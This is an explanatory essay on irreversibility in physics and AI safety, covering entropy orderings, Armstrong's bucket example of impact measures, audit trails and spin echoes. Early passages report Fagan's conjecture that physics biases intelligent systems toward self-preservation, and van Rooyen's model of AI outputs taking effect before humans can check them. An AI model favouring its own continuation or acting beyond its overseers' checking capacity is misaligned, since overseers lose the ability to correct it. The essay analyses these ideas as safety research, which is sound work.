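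Fagan acknowledges that highly intelligent systems that successfully preserve themselves pose the harder safety problem. The limits are meant to describe which systems are physically sustainable, and Fagan does not propose enforcing them in software. To protect anything other than the AI itself, the theory would need an account of which changes to the outside world people or the AI could repair.

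Fagan also argues that physics biases intelligent systems towards self-preservation, because a system that loses internal structure has to use resources to rebuild it. The minimum required is tiny. If each operation of the 1,000-watt computer erases one bit, the minimum for rebuilding a gigabyte equals about eight microseconds of its normal work. Relearning the lost information could take far more, but how much depends on the task, not on Landauer's limit. The bias also depends on a drive to maximise throughput, which Fagan presents as a conjecture.

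Van Rooyen's paper concerns AI systems that act faster than anyone can check their outputs. In its basic model, outputs wait in a queue, and any output still waiting after a deadline takes effect unchecked. If outputs arrive at rate λ and can be checked at a higher rate μ, and the deadline is Δt, the share that goes unchecked is exp(−(μ − λ)Δt). For example, with a one-minute deadline and capacity for ten checks a minute on average, about 14% of outputs go unchecked when eight arrive per minute, and 61% when 9.5 arrive.

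Unchecked outputs may create more work. Suppose each leads to half a new task on average, such as correcting a mistake. According to van Rooyen's equations, the system then collapses once about 7.6 fresh tasks arrive per minute, and it recovers only when the rate falls below five. After the collapse, no output gets checked in time, so each fresh task eventually produces two tasks in all (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and five fresh tasks a minute use up the system's full capacity of ten tasks a minute. If each unchecked output leads to one or more new tasks, reducing the load can't restore the system at all, and its operators have to reset it or intercept the unchecked outputs. An experiment on a working computer pipeline, with this feedback deliberately built in, showed both the sudden collapse and the delayed recovery.

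The irreversibility in this argument is the loss of future options when a system acts on an unchecked output. Van Rooyen also assigns each such action the Landauer bound for one bit, but calls this an accounting convention and the amount "numerically negligible". None of the formal results depends on its value. In Sagawa's box, erasing a bit need not increase total entropy, so logical irreversibility alone doesn't justify assigning any positive entropy production.

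As van Rooyen points out, the basic queue satisfies detailed balance because its length changes by only one at a time. A chain that is reversible in the probabilist's sense is therefore being used to count actions that nobody can take back. The argument depends on those actions being hard to undo, but not on thermodynamics. This is plausible for a settled payment, but not for a draft that someone can correct after the deadline.

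Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, come closer to measuring what an agent can undo. They argue that artificial agents with vulnerable bodies would have reason to preserve their future options, and might come to protect others whose survival affects their own. They describe the irreversibility of a change as "proportional to the time and energy required to undo it". Taking the lid off a glass jar is therefore much easier to reverse than breaking the jar. The extreme case is a terminal state, from which the agent cannot recover by its own actions, even if someone else could repair it.

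This definition is based on the second law, but the entropy that a change produces doesn't determine how much energy or time it takes to undo. A jar that falls and breaks turns only a few joules into heat, but melting enough glass to make another takes about a million. The effort also depends on the agent's means, since an agent with a cupboard of spare vases can easily replace a broken one. The definition also needs some way to weigh time against energy, since one method of repair may be faster while another uses less energy.

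The second law helps explain why a body needs constant maintenance. But the argument about keeping options open mainly requires states that the agent can't leave. A simulated world could include such states, along with gradual wear, without modelling heat.

### Training steps and audit trails

A training step changes an AI model's parameters θ to θ − ηU(θ), where U is usually the slope of the error and η is the step size. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if the algorithm takes one step forward and then one step with the sign of η reversed. Their result is not about whether people can undo a model's training, although the title might suggest that nobody can.

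Suppose a single parameter equals 1, the slope always equals the parameter, and η is 0.1. The forward step goes from 1 to 0.9. The backward step uses the slope at 0.9, so it reaches 0.99, missing the starting point by 0.01. With η at 0.01, it misses by only 0.0001. Ziyin and colleagues show that, for small steps, this mismatch agrees with three other measures of irreversibility, including a form of entropy production that is unrelated to the physical temperature of the chips. To calculate it, they add artificial noise with a "virtual temperature" and then let the noise shrink to zero. Without the noise, the reverse steps would often have probability zero, and the entropy production would be infinite, as it is for the second hand of a clock.

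The example step is still easy to undo. Anyone who knows the rule can divide 0.9 by 0.9 and recover the original 1. An engineer can also load a saved checkpoint, which restores the model bit for bit, as van Rooyen notes. Ziyin and colleagues cite the difficulty of making a model forget one piece of training data as a sign of irreversibility. But engineers usually want to remove only that piece and keep everything the model learned afterwards, which is different from returning to an earlier state.

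The argument relies only on the asymmetry between forward and backward steps. It implies that training favours parameters where the updates are small, as well as reducing the error. Raising the learning rate made the updates fluctuate less in a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), as the theory predicts, but more in a simple linear model.

In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) calls a financial decision "reversible" if someone, such as an auditor, can use the final action and the institution's records to reconstruct how the AI system made it. A standard σ specifies which details matter. Han models the system as a Markov chain in which each AI agent passes its output to the next, but states in an appendix that "reversible" does not refer to detailed balance, its usual meaning for Markov chains.

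Han's property is a form of logical reversibility. Several processes may lead to the same loan denial, and the records have to show which one occurred. Sagawa makes ERASE logically reversible in the same way, by storing the old bit in a second memory. If a thousand processes are equally likely given the denial, the institution must keep at least log₂ 1,000 bits about the case, or about ten. Han points out that keeping that many bits isn't sufficient, because they may be about something else.

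Rerunning the current system can't replace those records. In an experiment with real credit data, a routine update moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the earlier denial. In another test, a system gave perfectly repeatable results because it approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the historical model had denied.

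Han's argument doesn't require detailed balance, low entropy production, or the ability to undo the decision. A bank may be able to reconstruct every step of a loan denial after the applicant has lost the house. It may overturn a denial on appeal without finding out why the system denied the loan.

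## Where the arrow of time does limit what an agent can undo

Entropy is a poor measure of harm, but the second law does prevent every agent from undoing some changes. Suppose a robot is in a sealed, insulated room with two one-kilogram blocks of copper, one at 300 K and one at 400 K, and nothing else in the room can absorb heat. The robot pushes the blocks together, and both end up at 350 K. It can use a heat pump and a charged battery to make one block hotter than the other again, but it can't restore both original temperatures. If it cools one block to 300 K, the other ends up at 408 K or more. If it heats one block to only 400 K, the other can't get below 306 K.

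The blocks' total entropy depends on the product of their temperatures. This product rose from 120,000 to 122,500 after the blocks touched, and no machine in the room can lower it. This limit holds only while nothing outside the room can absorb the entropy. With an open window, the robot could send the surplus heat outside and restore both blocks.

### Entropy as an order of what can be reached

*The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, by the physicists Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason, builds the concept of entropy from limits of this kind. It starts from a relation between equilibrium states. A state Y is "adiabatically accessible" from a state X if someone can change X into Y using a device that returns to its initial state and a weight that may end up higher or lower. The weight supplies or stores work, like the robot's battery. The process can be as violent as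 one likes, and the device may include a clever scientist or a gorilla that jumps on the system.

In one of their examples, a container with a piston holds a pound of hydrogen. If someone lets go of the piston, the gas expands explosively and settles at a larger volume. A falling weight can push the piston back, but the gas then has more energy than it started with, and no device can remove the surplus and still end up unchanged. The expanded state is therefore accessible from the compressed one, but not the other way round. Accessibility requires less than Planck's complete recovery, because the weight doesn't have to return to its old height.

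Lieb and Yngvason prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a quantity S, the entropy, such that a state Y is accessible from a state X exactly when S(Y) is at least S(X). They define it without reference to molecules or heat. No device can bring about a change that would lower S. Some process can bring about any other change, at least in the ideal limit, although a particular robot may not have the equipment.

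Most of the assumptions are easy to accept. If X can become Y and Y can become Z, then X can become Z. Two systems side by side can undergo together any changes they could undergo separately. Doubling the amount of matter, dividing a system into portions, or adding a speck of dust doesn't alter which changes are possible. Comparability is harder to justify. It requires that, for any two states with the same chemical composition, at least one is accessible from the other. Many earlier theories assumed this, whereas Lieb and Yngvason derive it from further axioms about pressure and thermal contact.

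The scaling assumption excludes very small and very large systems. *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1997) points out that two suns can't merge into one larger sun with the same properties. According to *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), if the parts of a system are correlated, the usual entropy, which counts microstates, may have the required properties only approximately, as the system becomes large.

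Scaling and combining systems turns the ordering of states into a numerical entropy. Let a kilogram of copper have entropy 0 at 300 K and entropy 1 at 400 K. Its entropy at 350 K is the largest share of the kilogram that could have started at 400 K, with the rest at 300 K. Putting half a kilogram at 400 K in contact with half a kilogram at 300 K brings both to 350 K, so the share is at least 0.5. A heat engine running between the two portions allows a larger share, because it uses some of the heat to raise the weight. With the engine, 536 grams can start at 400 K and the whole kilogram can still finish at 350 K. With any more hot copper, the kilogram would end up too warm and nothing could remove the excess heat, so the entropy at 350 K is 0.536. Any other quantity that follows the same ordering and adds up across systems must give the same answer, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

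Without comparability, the order of states fixes only a range for the entropy. In *The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states*, Lieb and Yngvason (2013) imagine two pieces of copper joined by a thin layer that conducts heat. At first, an experimenter can only warm a piece by rubbing it or let heat flow through the layer. A state with the pieces at 300 K and 400 K is then not comparable with one in which both are at 320 K, because neither operation can cool a piece from 320 K to 300 K, and heat flow can't cool the hotter piece below 350 K, where the two temperatures become equal. The entropy of the uneven state could be anything between that of two pieces at 300 K and that of two at 350 K. If the experimenter can also separate the pieces and run an ideal heat engine between them, the range shrinks to a single value, the entropy of two pieces at 346 K.

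The states an agent can reach therefore depend on the available devices. Uffink's example is two vessels of fluid at different temperatures. Stirring and thermal contact alone can't make the vessels exchange temperatures in either direction, but a heat pump can do it in both. Uffink also notes that when substances mix or react chemically, the theorem holds only one way. Entropy still can't fall, but a rise no longer guarantees that some process leads from one state to the other.

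Lieb and Yngvason consider comparability implausible for states far from equilibrium. For example, if a strong heat flow is essential to a state, making that state equivalent to one without the flow would require turning the flow on and off reversibly. They also doubt that an exploding bomb has a meaningful entropy, because nobody can reproduce its state or describe it with a few measurements.

### The same order for an agent

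Lieb and Yngvason suggest that an ingenious reader might apply their logical structure in another field. A Markov decision process has at least the first ingredient, a relation of accessibility between states. If nothing in the process is random, one state is accessible from another when some sequence of actions leads there. States that are accessible from each other form a group. The agent can move freely within a group but can never return once it leaves.

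Suppose a robot can go anywhere in a room containing three vases, which it can break but not repair. Its possible states fall into eight groups, one for each possible set of broken vases. If the robot could repair every vase, there would be only one group, and any quantity that followed the order would be constant. Lieb and Yngvason observe that an ideal mechanical system is like this: every state is accessible from every other, so all its states have the same entropy.

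We can get a quantity that behaves like entropy by giving each vase a positive weight and adding up the weights of the broken ones. The total rises with each breakage and never falls. But weights of 1, 1 and 1 work as well as weights of 1, 1 and 1,000. The order doesn't determine whether breaking vase 1 is worse than breaking vase 2, because the robot can't get from either result to the other. There are 48 ways to rank the eight groups from first to last without contradicting the order. The potential h, learned from recordings of a random agent, would provide one set of weights, but nothing about the order makes those weights better than others.

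Thermodynamics avoids this problem because a heat pump can lower the entropy of one body by raising that of another, and the smallest possible rise sets the exchange rate. The robot can't mend vase 1 by breaking vase 2. But if a shop would exchange one large vase for two small ones, in either direction, the large vase would have to be weighted twice as heavily as a small one. Scaling doesn't help either, because cutting a vase in half doesn't produce two smaller vases.

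A person's preferences can supply the comparisons that are missing from the order of reachable states. Lieb and Yngvason mention a very similar theorem that I. N. Herstein and John Milnor proved in 1953 in utility theory, where gambles take the place of scaled portions of matter. If the owner is indifferent between losing vase 2 for certain and taking a 50% chance of losing vase 1, then vase 1 has twice the weight of vase 2. Further choices of this kind would fix the weight of vase 3.

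### Armstrong's bucket of water

The groups also depend on how finely the modeller describes the world. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot that has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket in. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. If people care only about the volume of water in the bucket, the robot can undo this by refilling it from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, restoring it will take a lot of difficult work. If they care about the exact molecules, the action is irreversible.

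A finer description gives the robot more to put back, so it can make fewer actions reversible but never more.

Armstrong argues that nearly every action is strictly irreversible, and that people call an action reversible when they don't care about the difference it leaves behind. The bucket might hold ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or the last bath water of somebody's late husband. Telling the robot to avoid the bucket is not a general solution, because almost any action does irreparable harm by the standard of some possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such harm would do nothing. Armstrong concludes that a measure of impact or irreversibility must include some information about human preferences.

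Alexander Turner objected to the framing in the discussion below the post. Turner had proposed attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve various other goals. Kicking the bucket would change the agent's ability to achieve most of them, so a sufficiently farsighted agent would walk around it. Turner argued that literal reversibility hardly matters and that the aim is to stop the agent from taking so much power that people can no longer get it to do what they want. Armstrong answered that kicking the bucket, or something equivalent, is sometimes necessary, and that only human preferences determine when.

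Victoria Krakovna thought the discussion of molecules distracted from Armstrong's main point, which was that a measure with no information about values can't distinguish a valuable bucket from a worthless one. She suggested that if the robot is on its way to put out a fire, the designer can reduce the weight of the impact penalty relative to the goal. If the contents of the bucket matter, the designer can give more weight to the states or goals that depend on them. The designer can do this without asking anybody, because the starting state contains evidence of what people want. A carefully balanced bucket, for instance, suggests that somebody put effort into placing it. Armstrong agreed, and added that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact, so the robot needs to know only part of their values.

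Donald Hobson tried to define reversibility without relying on human judgement. He counts a description as good if it helps predict the near future, as the average speed of sand in a shaken box does and a scrambled code computed from one atom's position doesn't. An action is reversible if the robot could then restore all the good descriptions to approximately what they would have been had it done nothing. The salts in the bucket hardly matter if it is going to be emptied into the pool anyway, but they do matter if its contents are going into a nuclear reactor that will explode when the salts are wrong, because the error will then change the energy released and the radiation in the air.

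Armstrong replied that this resembles entropy, which also depends on treating many detailed states as the same, but that people's ideas of "acceptably similar" don't match the entropic ones. Someone who just needs a liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, while the widow would accept no substitute. Hobson answered that the important differences are those with large consequences, such as those that predictably affect a lot of energy. By that standard, the robot could reshuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards, but it couldn't twitch its elbow in a way it knew would cause a hurricane.

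Hobson's rule works for the reactor but not for the bath water, whose loss releases negligible energy. Entropy doesn't capture this loss either. If the pool and the bucket held water of the same composition, temperature and pressure, mixing them would leave the entropy unchanged, but the widow's bath water would still be gone. Judging sameness by entropy is too coarse for her and too fine for someone who wants any liquid, since alcohol and water have different entropies.

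### Control and information

In thermodynamics, the right level of description depends on what an agent can control. Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, treats the subject as a control theory, which studies what an outside agent can make a system do rather than what the system does by itself. Each set of tools an agent might have goes with a coarse-graining, a rule that smooths over the details those tools can't respond to. An agent whose tools allow a finer coarse-graining can do more with the system.

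Suppose a one-litre box contains enough air to fill it at atmospheric pressure, but all the air is in the left half. An agent whose tools respond only to the total energy and volume can't use this and might as well treat the air as already spread out. A second agent can trap the air by dropping a partition into the middle of the box, then let the air push the partition slowly to the right. At a constant temperature, this yields up to 70 joules of work. The second agent also assigns the air an entropy that is lower than the first agent's value by k ln 2 per molecule. Wallace argues that neither value is uniquely correct, because the appropriate entropy depends on the agent's tools.

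The second law then has two versions with different strengths. In the first, entropy is guaranteed never to decrease only if the agent's tools respect the coarse-graining used to define it. Finer tools can lower it. Wallace calls anything that does so a Maxwell demon of the first kind, after Maxwell's imaginary being that sorts molecules. For example, an agent that can tell two isotopes of chlorine apart could use their mixing to extract work and cool the gases. This would look miraculous to an agent that can't tell them apart, to whom the mixing makes no difference.

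Wallace shows that even an agent with complete control over every particle could not act as a demon of the second kind, which could run the electrical grid forever on heat from the surrounding air. The proof relies on the microscopic laws being invertible, meaning that they never turn two different states into the same one. If an agent could merge states, it could steer any system into its lowest-energy state and take out all the energy.

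An agent benefits from information only if it has the tools to use it. An agent that knew the position of every molecule in the litre of air but had only an ordinary piston would be no better off. Maxwell's demon has suitable tools, but to move the air into the left half of the box, it has to store at least 2.4 × 10²² bits of information, or about three trillion gigabytes. To repeat this indefinitely, it has to clear its memory. By Landauer's principle, that takes at least 70 joules at room temperature, which is all the work the compressed air could provide.

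An agent can sometimes go back without any such record. Suppose a rule cycles a system through a million microstates, and the system has just moved one step. An agent that can only wait for the original state to recur needs another 999,999 steps, while an agent that can apply the inverse rule needs one. The degree of reversibility φ is 1 for both, but φ₂, which allows only one step for the return, is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

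The second agent doesn't have to know which microstate the system is in, because the inverse rule works on all of them. A third agent might be unable to run the rule backwards but able to put the system into any microstate. To restore the system, this agent needs to know the original microstate, and recording which of the million it was takes 20 bits.

The inverse rule fails if something disturbs the system in the meantime. Suppose each step, forwards or backwards, has a 1% chance of a disturbance that moves the system to a different part of the cycle. After one step out and one step back, the chance that no disturbance has occurred is 98%. After a hundred steps each way, it is 13%.

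### The spin echo

Erwin Hahn found a physical example of recovery by this second method. His experiments, reported in *Spin Echoes* (1950), used the nuclei of hydrogen atoms in liquids, which act like tiny spinning magnets. A pulse of radio waves tips the nuclei so that they rotate together in a magnetic field, and their combined motion produces a signal in a coil. The field isn't perfectly even, so some nuclei turn faster than others. They soon point in all directions, and the signal disappears. If a second pulse follows at time τ after the first, the signal comes back by itself at time 2τ.

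In *Free Nuclear Induction*, Hahn compares the nuclei to runners who set off together round a track at different speeds and soon seem to be scattered at random. When the referee fires a gun, each runner turns round and runs back at the same speed as before. They all reach the starting line together, without anyone needing to know where any runner was.

In the simplest version of the experiment, the second pulse flips the arrangement, so that nuclei that were ahead of the average are now equally far behind. They keep turning in the same direction as before, and the fast ones catch up. If two runners start together at 4 and 5 metres a second, the faster is 100 metres ahead after 100 seconds. If that runner were then moved to 100 metres behind the other, the two would be level after another 100 seconds.

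The echo is weaker if the experimenter waits longer before the second pulse. In Hahn's analogy, tired runners may change speed or drop out, and then they no longer return to the line together. In the liquid, nuclei exchange energy with their surroundings, and molecules drift into places where the field is different. The second pulse recovers the order that the uneven field had hidden, but not the order lost through these processes.

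Loschmidt had imagined this kind of reversal for a gas. According to *Loschmidt Echo* (2012), Boltzmann replied that nobody could carry it out. That answer is still reasonable for most large systems, but researchers can now attempt reversals in quantum systems with few moving parts. Some who worked on spin echoes called their technique a "Loschmidt demon".

Philosophers have disagreed about what the echo implies for entropy. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) describes an argument by John Blatt, and later by Katinka Ridderbos and Michael Redhead, against defining equilibrium by coarse-graining. Coarse-graining is usually justified by the claim that nobody can distinguish the smoothed description from the true state. But the second pulse makes it possible to tell them apart, because nuclei in genuine equilibrium would give no echo. If the scattered nuclei were already in equilibrium,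 the return of the signal would also break the second law.

*A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) reports David Lavis and Peter Ainsworth's reply that the fall in entropy is not a problem, because skilful engineering has prepared one of the rare states from which entropy decreases. *The spin-echo system reconsidered* defends coarse-graining by arguing that physics needs a boundary between the microscopic and macroscopic scales, whether or not anyone can do experiments below it. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) instead proposes an entropy that takes account of the correlation that builds up between a nucleus's direction and its position, and that never falls during the experiment.

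Wallace's account makes the disagreement less serious. The scattered nuclei are equivalent to nuclei in equilibrium for an agent whose tools affect both in the same way, but the second pulse affects them differently. The loss of the signal is therefore irreversible for an experimenter who can only detect it with a coil, but reversible for a while for one who can also send the second pulse.

### What undoing costs

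Outside the sealed room, the robot can restore both copper blocks, but it has to pay. The resource it uses is free energy, which is energy available to do work. Lieb and Yngvason give the most work that anyone can extract from a system in surroundings at temperature T₀, if it starts in equilibrium with energy U and entropy S and ends with U₀ and S₀:

(U − U₀) − T₀(S − S₀).

The most work the robot could have obtained as the blocks went from their old state to their new one is also the least work it needs to change them back.

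The two blocks have the same total energy at 300 K and 400 K as they do at 350 K each, so the first bracket is zero. Copper has a heat capacity of about 385 joules per kilogram per kelvin, so their original entropy was lower by 385 × ln(122,500/120,000), or 7.9 joules per kelvin. If the air outside is at 300 K, restoring the blocks takes at least 300 × 7.9, or about 2,400 joules of work, all of which ends up as heat in that air. A phone battery holding 50,000 joules could supply enough work to restore them about twenty times, or fewer with a real heat pump.

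The robot therefore undoes its action locally, by using up something elsewhere. If the state includes the battery's charge, the robot hasn't returned to its earlier state, and each repair moves it into a group of states from which it can't get back to the previous ones. With a solar panel, it can recharge and keep making repairs as long as the sun shines and the surroundings can carry the heat away.

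In the discussion of the bucket, Michael Cohen suggested that the cost of recreating its contents could help measure impact without information about human preferences. Most goals don't depend on particular molecules, so an agent pursuing them loses roughly what it would cost to mix the same salts again. An expensive mixture would then bring a larger penalty than a cheap one. This measure captures an important part of what makes an action hard to undo, but it would undervalue the bath water.

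Free energy also can't replace missing information. However much power the robot has, it can't restore a deleted file that had no backup.

Even an ideal heat pump would only move the 7.9 joules per kelvin of entropy from the copper blocks to the air. Total entropy would not fall, so an agent judged by it would get no credit for returning the blocks to their original state.
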